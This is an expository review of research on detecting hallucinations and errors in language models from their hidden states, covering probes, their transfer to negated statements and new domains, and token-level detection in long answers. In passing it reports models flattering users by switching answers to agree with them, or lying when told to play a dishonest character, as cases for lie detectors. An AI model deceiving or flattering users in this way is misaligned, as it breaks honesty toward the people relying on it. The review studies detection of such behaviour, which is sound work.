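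One reason is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On about 80% of the factual questions, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong. A probe on Gemma's states can predict Llama's success on those questions by detecting whether Gemma will succeed. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right. On these questions, a model's own states had an advantage in all three factual sets, but not in mathematics.

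The advantage of about 5% that the paper reports is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states cover:

share = (AUROC of own states − AUROC of other model's states) / (1 − AUROC of other model's states)

In a version of the test that also included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, Gemma's lead on TriviaQA averaged 0.034 across layers, or 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, and was 0.081 at the best layer. The averages imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other model's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The lead is real, but even Gemma's own states barely predict its success on these questions.

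The comparison also puts Llama's states at a disadvantage. Exactly one of the two models is right on each of these questions, so any sign in Llama's states that Llama will answer correctly is misleading about Gemma. Such a sign is itself evidence of model-specific information, but part of the 0.034 could come from Llama's states making the probe less accurate rather than from Gemma's states making it more accurate.

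The researchers suggest that success on factual questions depends partly on what the model retrieves from memory, while the difficulty of a math problem comes from the problem itself. Consistent with this, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable about 25–40% of the way through the model, roughly where earlier work had found models retrieving facts about a subject.

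### What the question alone predicts

A simpler check uses only features of the question, without a second model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probed the hidden states of three small models just before they began to answer, and compared the probes with classifiers that used only the question's words, length and similar features. The probe had to beat the best of these classifiers.

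On a new set of 784 questions, hidden states helped predict which answers were correct, but only by a few percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The strongest baseline included a label for the expected difficulty of each question type. For Qwen, the gain was 2.4 points, which is within the variation between splits of the data.

The models differed much more on PopQA and TriviaQA samples with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Llama's hidden states added 24.9 points of accuracy on PopQA, and Qwen's added 4.4. On TriviaQA, Llama's gain was about 21 points, 2.2 times Qwen's. This comparison didn't include Gemma. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B, which is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

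Kazei points to a difference in training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had confidently answered wrong, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training. A probe could then succeed by detecting that Llama was about to refuse, but about 83% of the gain remained when Kazei left refusals out of the test. Perhaps learning when to refuse made Llama's states reflect more generally whether it had learned a fact, but comparing three model families that differ in many ways can't establish this.

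*Masked by Consensus* suggests that Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states might beat the question features by 25 points without containing any information that Qwen's or Gemma's lack. In that paper, a different Llama model's states had no overall advantage over another model's on TriviaQA. Any large language model's hidden states probably reflect how well known a person is, which a classifier based on words and length can barely detect. A probe trained on Qwen's states to predict which of Llama's answers are correct would test this explanation.

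Hidden states were more useful for predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. They outperformed the question features by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma. Kazei argues that this should be expected because the model itself produces the refusal, so something in its states must lead to it, whereas an answer's correctness depends on facts outside the model that it may never have represented.

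### Two answers to the same question

To control for question difficulty, Kirin compared correct and wrong answers that Ouro-RLTT gave to the same question. Ouro-RLTT is a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions were artificial logic problems whose answer was True, False or Unknown, and the probe read only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer.

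Across different questions, the probe first appeared to add a lot, with an AUROC of 0.758 compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. But on 1,164 new questions, those probabilities combined with six features of the question scored 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the interval around that gain (−0.006 to 0.109) just includes zero.

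When two answers to the same question were compared, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs. The probabilities and question features did so in only 52%. The hidden states therefore contained information that neither question difficulty nor the model's confidence in its tokens could explain.

However, the visible text contained it too. A simple classifier using the words in the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs, and a language model trained for the task did so in 72%. Kirin also found that the wrong answer usually came sooner. On a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came first and 52% otherwise. The probe may have detected that the model was reaching a conclusion too quickly.

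That clue would be missing if a model replied "Sydney" without any reasoning. The result is also specific to the logic task so far. The figure was 53% on a set of school math problems and 57% on a related version of the model, neither clearly above chance. If several complete answers are available, their level of agreement is already a good guide to when the model should decline to answer, and the early probe added nothing measurable to it.

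### Choosing among listed answers

The hardest baseline to beat may be the model's own choice when the prompt lists all the options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways of scoring multiple-choice questions. In cloze scoring, the researcher adds each option to the question separately and computes that option's probability, so the prompt never includes the alternatives. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability.

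Suppose the options for Australia's capital are Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. In cloze scoring, "Sydney" may get a high probability partly because it is the most familiar name. In lettered scoring, the model can compare "Sydney" with "Canberra" before it chooses. A weak result in cloze scoring might therefore reflect the question format more than a lack of knowledge.

This distinction affects how to interpret the accuracy gains from hidden states that Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They scored each option by how far its hidden state lay along a direction from wrong answers toward correct ones. They computed the direction from 50 labeled questions, much as Marks and Tegmark did. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, this raised accuracy from 41% to 61% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 46% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B.

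But the baseline was cloze scoring, which presents each option without the others, and the gains might shrink or disappear if the models were given all the options together. The method also processes each option separately, so under the same conditions the hidden states do seem to contain information beyond the option's own probability. That doesn't mean they contain knowledge the model can't express. Gekhman and colleagues' average gap of 40% also came from scoring answers one at a time, and it might narrow if the models were shown rival answers together.

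The method gained most on TruthfulQA, but that result is hard to interpret because the truthful answers there differ from the false ones in length and hedging. A direction computed from 50 of its questions can capture these differences in style. Such a direction raised accuracy by 38–52 percentage points, compared with only 5–13 for one computed from science questions. The larger gain could come from style or from a distinct representation of common misconceptions. Using truthful and false answers matched for length and hedging would help separate these explanations.

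Other ways of reading the output can also make it look less informative than it is. One common method is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and use the probability of a "true" label as the score. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) tested the version of this method in a software library, lm-polygraph, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam set. Averaged over several Qwen3 models, its AUROC was 0.503, no better than guessing. Comparing the probabilities of the two possible labels raised the AUROC to 0.660. The library read the probability at a point where the model would hardly ever write either label. In a larger Qwen model, the labels' median probability there was about one in a million. A probe compared with the library's score would have seemed to reveal hidden knowledge that was already available in the output.

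Lettered scoring requires someone to supply the options, and a user who asks a chatbot for Australia's capital doesn't supply any. The system could instead sample several answers and choose among them. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether hidden states could help it choose. For each TriviaQA question, they had a model write five answers and used the direction computed from science questions to select one. The selected answers were correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's usual answers, at 36.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 46.7%. The researchers attributed the failure to the change in format, since the direction came from short, uniform answers and the model had written longer, more varied ones.

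## Whether the signal carries over to new subjects, phrasings and tasks

Armstrong and colleagues' direction worked on short, listed options but failed on freely written answers, and many probes fail in a similar way when the data change. A probe might succeed on its original data because hidden states contain one general mark of error, which appears whether a model gets a capital, a drug dose or a tax rate wrong. Alternatively, the probe might rely on one or more of many narrower patterns that have little in common, such as one for cities in the wrong country and another for wrong sums.

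A test on data similar to the training data can't show whether the signal is general, because the probe does well either way. This matters because nobody has labels for every subject. If the signal is general, a developer could train a probe on capital cities, where answers are easy to check, and use it on questions whose answers are hard to check.

### Negated statements

In one early test, probes failed to transfer to negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model, LLaMA-30b. A probe trained on other subjects classified 82.6% of science statements correctly, but only 40.8% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy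 on the negated science statements only to 52.6%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a statement as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

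In sentences about cities and countries, the product τp is 1 when the city is in the country and −1 when it isn't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true (τ = 1) and negated (p = −1), so the product is −1. In effect, t_P shows whether the city and country match, and t_G shows whether the whole sentence is true. The two always agree in affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those picks up both.

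The probe's performance on negated sentences then depends on which of the two directions is stronger. Suppose they are at right angles and the probe's direction is their sum. A true affirmative sentence scores the sum of their squared lengths, and a true negated one scores the difference. False sentences get the same scores with the sign reversed.

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | Verdicts on negated sentences |
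|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | Reversed |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No better than guessing |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Correct |

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on five of six topics and tested them on the sixth. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences, while t_P misclassified nearly every negated sentence. t_G also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. Before testing on a held-out topic, they subtracted that topic's average state. This requires a sample of statements on the new topic, and the threshold would be misplaced if nearly all of them were true.

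Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar progression within one model. They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's city sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probe almost always scored false statements above true ones. The probe worked in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing.

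The early layers therefore seem to register mainly whether two names belong together, which roughly fits the recall view, and later layers take the "not" into account. The false city sentences are nearly pure within-frame errors. An answer like "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains no negation, so either direction could flag it if the model has learned the right pair. The failures on negation are therefore better evidence of what a probe detects than of whether it would catch an ordinary wrong detail.

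Probes seem to transfer better from affirmative to negated statements in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements from eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. However, the study counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success. It also used only one layer per model, roughly a third to two-fifths of the way through. Given what Poulis and colleagues found, weaker models might reach the same stage in later layers.

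### Harder tasks and different instructions

Poulis and colleagues also built harder tasks from the same facts about cities, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain failures. One example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on a two-city version of this task scored only 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained a usable signal that the first probe had not learned to detect. The two-city version may be a different task for the model, because it can be solved by checking each city separately without counting.

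The arithmetic tasks produced both the best and the worst transfer. Wrong results differed from the right ones by at most 10, so these are within-frame errors too. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and combined city sentences. This is some of the best evidence for a general signal, because the sums and city sentences share almost no vocabulary. But a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on them under one of the prompts, so the model had probably not computed the result by the end of the statement.

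Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the truth directions for simple city sentences almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when it was added. But different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions, and asking it raised the transfer from single-operation sums to city sentences from 0.96 to 1.0. These results suggest that a probe should be trained with the kind of prompt it will be used on. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

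### Typos, word order and translation

When a probe fails on new data, the hidden states may lack the information, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to isolate the first possibility by training a new probe on each altered version of the dataset. They added typos or stray punctuation to sentences, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish.

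On Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation and unusual word order lowered the score roughly in proportion to how much they raised the text's perplexity. Translation lowered it more, though it hardly changed perplexity. Negation did not lower the score once the probe had trained on negated sentences, which suggests that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated sentences came from the probes, not from information missing in the model's representations.

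Scores declined about as fast on exam questions the model answered correctly as on the full set. The largest model's scores fell the most for a given rise in perplexity, with a standardized slope of −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B compared with −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. This is a reason to doubt that scale makes truth signals more robust in general, though it doesn't directly contradict Bao and colleagues, who tested whether one direction works with and without "not".

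Haller and colleagues infer that models store knowledge in a fragile form tied to familiar wording. Some alterations may instead have damaged the detail itself, since a typo in "Canberra" or in an atomic number can make the fact unrecognizable or even change it. A within-frame error depends entirely on that one word or number. The researchers also did not test natural paraphrases, because unusual rewordings are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. A probe that catches "The capital of Australia is Sydney" might therefore still catch "Sydney is Australia's capital".

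### New subjects and new kinds of question

The strongest evidence for local regularities comes from answers that models wrote themselves. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-7B. The wrong answers mix several kinds of mistake, including failed recall, misread passages and calculation errors.

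Most probes did much worse on other sets than on their own. For most pairs of probes, the cosine between their directions was below 0.5. Two random directions in the same 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so "near-orthogonal", the term Azizian and colleagues use, is too strong. When they limited each probe to a few dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of the dimensions they used.

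But probes for the three general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, did transfer to one another, while those for biology and mathematics did not transfer to other sets. A wrong capital or date is a general-knowledge error, so probes are more likely to carry over for that kind of error than the paper's title implies.

Probes trained on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. Azizian and colleagues then tried to build the seventh set's direction as a weighted sum of the other six, choosing the weights with labels from the seventh set, but this also did worse than the directly trained probe. A more complex detector that combined 16 small neural networks was no better than a linear probe.

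Poor transfer also makes it hard to set a threshold. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a new task. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method reduced the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found a similar gap for classifiers that use selected neurons. Across five models and six fields of knowledge, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 between fields. By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for probes transferred among geography, science and history, but it tested only 12 facts per subject on one small model, whose false answers were deliberate lies rather than honest mistakes. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic and found the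 most transferable signal in hidden states, though the signal transferred well in only some of its six models.

Bao and colleagues had more success with probes trained on simple statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They applied one to Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to TriviaQA questions, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. By these figures, it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones, so it is useful for filtering but misses most errors. On MMLU exam questions, probes trained on the simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

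The training data may explain part of the difference between these results, because a model's own answers give a probe more cues specific to one data set, such as question difficulty, than templates that differ only in a name. The "True" and "False" tags used by Bhandari and colleagues also removed some cues, and probes trained with them transferred better than ordinary ones in most cases. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many probes failed when models played characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. They call for training data that separates truth from related features.

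Training on more varied data may also help. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on a single data set lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 transferred robustly between tasks. The six data sets in Azizian and colleagues' experiment may have been too few.

### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

Ying and colleagues argue that the positive and negative results are compatible. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, so it can fail in other domains even though a general direction exists.

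The tests mainly used Llama-3.3-70B and covered five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A language model wrote most of the false statements to sound plausible, so many are probably within-frame errors, but the ethical and logical ones are not errors of detail. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. However, they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, in which the model either changed its answer to agree with a user or was told by the prompt to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, including both kinds of lying.

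To separate the directions, Ying and colleagues used a process of repeated removal:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every hidden state and train another probe on what is left. Repeat this to collect several general directions.
3. Do the same for groups of domains, so that directions shared by only some of them are also removed.
4. Train probes on each domain separately, using whatever remains.

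The first general direction was 85–100% accurate, depending on the domain. The directions from the last step still worked well in their own domain but had close to chance accuracy in others. In another experiment, the researchers erased the information a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes trained on the other kinds still worked on their own data, but now transferred to some domains and failed on others, as expected if groups of domains share directions.

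The hypothesis predicts that broad training will recover a general direction even where probes trained on single domains fail to transfer. It also allows that a broadly trained probe could miss a new kind of falsehood, so it is hard to refute with any one failure.

However, a probe that succeeds on all its training domains hasn't necessarily found a feature they share. Suppose truth affects one number in the hidden state for statements about capitals and a different number for statements about drugs. A probe that adds the two numbers will classify both subjects perfectly, but it will be useless for a third subject in which truth affects another number. Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern, in that training one probe on all seven sets worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions might be combinations of specific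 ones. Testing on a domain left out of training is a better check, and it also measures whether the probe can detect errors in a new subject.

Their intervention experiment is consistent with that doubt. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the hidden states along most domain-specific directions favored correct answers to SimpleQA questions over wrong ones, while shifting along the general direction favored the wrong ones. The average changes in log-probability were small (+0.05 and −0.07), and the wrong answers came from other questions, so they were less plausible than "Sydney".

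Ying and colleagues also explain why the ordinary cosine between two probes can mislead. They replace it with a version that takes account of how much the hidden states vary:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √[(uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv)]

u and v are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how the numbers in the hidden states vary, separately and together. Suppose each hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes' weights are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, which suggests that the probes disagree almost completely, but the adjusted cosine is 0.995 because the second number barely varies.

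The adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that domain and is nearly always right there, so a probe whose scores agree with it must do well too. The measure shows that directions described as orthogonal can still classify examples similarly, but computing it requires labels from the new domain to train a probe there.

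### Statistics that shift between subjects

Some detectors avoid training on labels by computing a statistic from the hidden states, but they too can fail when the subject changes. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, studied three of these in Llama-3.1-8B. The hidden score measures how widely an answer's token states spread out:

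hidden score = (1/m) log det(HHᵀ)

H is the matrix of hidden states for m tokens. Matrix entropy measures how evenly these states are spread across directions, and the attention score measures how strongly tokens attend to themselves.

The researchers used a fixed template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", for questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and how many times a word appears in a list. They changed only the number to create pure within-frame errors, and created other faults for comparison. The AUROCs below are for the most severe version of each fault, at the best layer.

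| Fault | Subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number | History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number | Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number | All three | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to another question | All three | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repetition with contradictory numbers | All three | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

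The statistics respond much more strongly to irrelevant answers than to wrong numbers, so a good average on a mixed set of hallucinations could hide a failure to detect wrong details in on-topic answers. Wrong numbers also become harder to detect when the subjects are combined. Typical scores differ more between subjects than between correct and wrong answers, so a single threshold mostly separates history answers from multiplication answers.

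To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues compared each answer with six altered versions, made by changing its number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5. They computed the statistic for each version and measured how many standard deviations the original's value was from the average of the six. For the smallest errors across all three subjects, this raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

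The correction must do more than make scores comparable across subjects, because without it the hidden score had reached only 0.88 on the smallest errors even in multiplication, its best subject. It also compares the answer with alternatives, which include the correct answer when a wrong number is off by 1, 2 or 5. For Australia's capital, the equivalent would be to compare "Sydney" with a list of other cities that includes Canberra. That is feasible for capitals, but much harder when nobody knows the plausible alternatives. Even with such a list, a strong learned link between Australia and Sydney might still make "Sydney" look correct.

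## Finding one wrong detail inside a long answer

Comparing a detail with its alternatives, as Yeats and colleagues did, requires knowing which detail to check. Most experiments so far used single sentences or short answers, which contain only one detail to check. But a chatbot's reply to a medical question may contain 50 names, doses and dates, and only one of them may be wrong. A detector that labels the whole reply "wrong" does little to help a reader find the error.

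### Why averaging hides the error

Suppose a researcher represents a 200-token answer by the average of its hidden states. If one token's hidden state changes, the average moves by 1/200 of that change. In a model that works from left to right, a wrong token can also change the hidden states of the tokens after it, so the total effect may be larger.

Averaging a probe's scores over an answer shrinks the effect of one wrong token faster than it shrinks the ordinary variation between tokens. Say the scores are normally distributed across tokens with a standard deviation of 1, and a wrong token scores 2 points higher on average than a sound one. The probe's AUROC on single tokens is then 0.92. In the average of 200 scores, the difference falls to 2/200, or 0.01, while the standard deviation falls only to 1/√200, or 0.07, if the tokens vary independently. The AUROC for telling a sound answer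 from one with a single wrong token is then 0.54.

Using the highest score in the answer avoids this dilution, but four or five of the 199 correct tokens will typically score more than 2 points above average by chance. A detector therefore needs either a much stronger signal or some information about which tokens to check.

Even within a wrong detail, the signal may be concentrated in one token. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied answers in which annotators had marked passages that a source document did not support. It measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy separated the first token of a marked passage from unmarked tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens it did little better than guessing. For example, if a model splits "Sydney" into two tokens, it is almost certain of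 the second once it has written the first. Hidden states might keep the signal for longer, but Snel and Oh did not test this, and Orgad and colleagues also got their best results at the exact answer tokens.

### Labeling every name and date

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as a model writes it. They asked five models for detailed answers about subjects such as famous people, court cases and medical research. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations in each answer and marked them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinations. These included real names and dates used in the wrong place, as well as invented ones.

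The labels are noisy: when the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 details were wrong, Claude would flag about 81 of them along with 142 correct ones, so only 36% of its flags would be right. If 300 were wrong, 69% of its flags would be right. A person who checked 50 labels on the models' own answers agreed with 84% of them, but we would expect about that much agreement in either case, so the check doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

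Correct details are probably mislabeled as errors most often when they are obscure, because a detail that Claude can't verify counts as an error. A probe that recognizes obscure subjects would then match many labels even when the model's answer is right.

The simplest probe is linear and reads a layer near the end of the model. Its training has to deal with labeled phrases that are longer than the actual mistake. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only "02" is wrong. The researchers therefore combined two losses:

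loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × phrase loss

The token loss penalizes every low-scoring token in a wrong phrase, while the phrase loss depends only on the highest-scoring token. If three tokens in a wrong phrase score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the token loss is about 4.7 and the phrase loss about 0.1. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mostly from the most informative one. For a sound phrase, the phrase loss is low only if all the tokens score low.

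### Results on long answers

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of wrong details the method catches when it flags 10% of the correct ones. Semantic entropy samples ten continuations from just before a detail and measures how much their meanings differ. For TriviaQA, it samples ten complete answers instead.

| Test data | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
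|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 30% | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65, 24% | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84, 55% | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |

The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's weights. Since this changes the hidden states, its higher scores don't show what the original states contained. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged, so its score of 0.87 is better evidence of what those states contained.

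The TriviaQA results are inflated because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right or wrong on all five tries, which makes question difficulty a strong clue to whether an answer is correct. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92, but the probe led on LongFact, 0.85 to 0.74. Entropy probably works less well in long answers because a sentence can often continue in many correct ways.

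Asking the models directly also worked much worse on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether a given sentence contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81–0.89 for short answers and 0.58–0.68 for long ones. Training the models to answer this question helped only slightly. But the researchers did not compare the probes with a classifier given only the text, so some of the probes' lead could come from cues in the text, such as the kind of detail or how obscure it looks.

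Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short answers did not close the gap. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the gap was less than 0.05. So, at least with this method, developers can't avoid the expense of labeling long answers by training on trivia questions instead.

### Errors in another model's text

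Obeso and colleagues tested probes on each of five models using answers written by the other models, and the AUROC was usually within 0.02–0.04 of that of the writing model's own probe. Probes on larger models did better whichever model wrote the text, and larger models' answers were harder to check. Both patterns make sense if the signal depends mainly on what the reading model has learned about the subject. The larger models' LoRA probes also had more trainable parameters, which may explain part of their advantage.

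In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested whether a second model can find the exact token where an error begins. They measured this with average precision, roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over different thresholds. Their main detector scored 0.36 on SmolLM2's answers when it used SmolLM2's own hidden states, and 0.47 when it used those of Gemma 2, a slightly larger model reading the same answers.

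A stronger reader may have learned more facts, so the researchers also had SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, read answers by the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The best score was 0.24 with SmolLM2's states and 0.22 with Mistral's own. This small difference doesn't show that the outside reader is better, because the test contained only 57 tokens where errors began, and the simpler classifiers scored higher with Mistral's own states. But these results give little reason to think that a model's states contain much information about where its errors begin that an outside reader's states lack.

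In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark wrong tokens in GPT-4o-mini's math solutions. Their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 61–65 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of wrong tokens caught with the share of flags that are right. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model not trained for the task, scored 51–56. The small detector also flagged 5–11% of the tokens in fully correct solutions. A math error is easier to check from the text than a wrong capital for Australia, because the reader can work out the right result without having memorized it.

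### Names, dates and false connections

Obeso and colleagues also split the results for Llama-3.1-8B by type of detail. Dates, people and organizations were the most common types. The AUROC was broadly similar across all types with at least 200 examples, so this test gives no sign that wrong dates are much harder to find than wrong names. But the split doesn't separate invented names from real names used in the wrong place, a distinction that matters more for within-frame errors.

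Some errors aren't confined to a single name or number. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real institution and a real year, but the claim may be false for the person described. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases. Most labels were short, with a median of five tokens. Obeso and colleagues list false connections between real things as the main limit of their approach.

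The topic of a wrong detail may matter more than its grammatical type. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida had models change one keyword in a true sentence, such as a musician's country from Scotland to Ireland. The same models then judged the sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the errors when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it caught more than 80% of the errors about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects with more Wikipedia page views. These figures come from the model's answers, so a probe might show a different pattern.

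### Errors a model reads and errors it writes

Kadotani and colleagues inserted errors deliberately, while Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on mistakes that models made without being told to. For a given text, a model's hidden states are the same whether it wrote "Sydney" itself or a researcher inserted the word. But the two methods can collect different errors, because a researcher may insert a word the model would hardly ever choose.

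To check whether their planted errors were realistic, Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed keyword and had the model fill the gap. The model filled in the planted word 3.17% of the time, compared with about 0.8% expected by chance. They take this as evidence that the planted errors resemble natural ones. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model filled in a different word almost 97% of the time, although many of those words may have been correct.

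*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that directly compared a model's own errors with planted ones. Llama-2-13B summarized news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked anything the source did not support. To plant errors, the researchers took human-written texts and changed either the text or its source so that the two no longer agreed. They then trained probes on one kind of error and tested them on both. The table gives F1 for deciding whether a response contains any error.

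| Trained on | Tested on | Summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own errors | Model's own errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Planted errors | Model's own errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Model's own errors | Planted errors | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Planted errors | Planted errors | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Probes trained on planted errors detected those errors most easily, but did much worse on the model's own errors. Even a useless detector can get a high F1 score when errors are common. A weighted coin scored 0.43, 0.79 and 0.71 on the model's own errors in the three tasks. The probe trained on planted errors did no better than the coin on restaurants and only slightly better on conversations.

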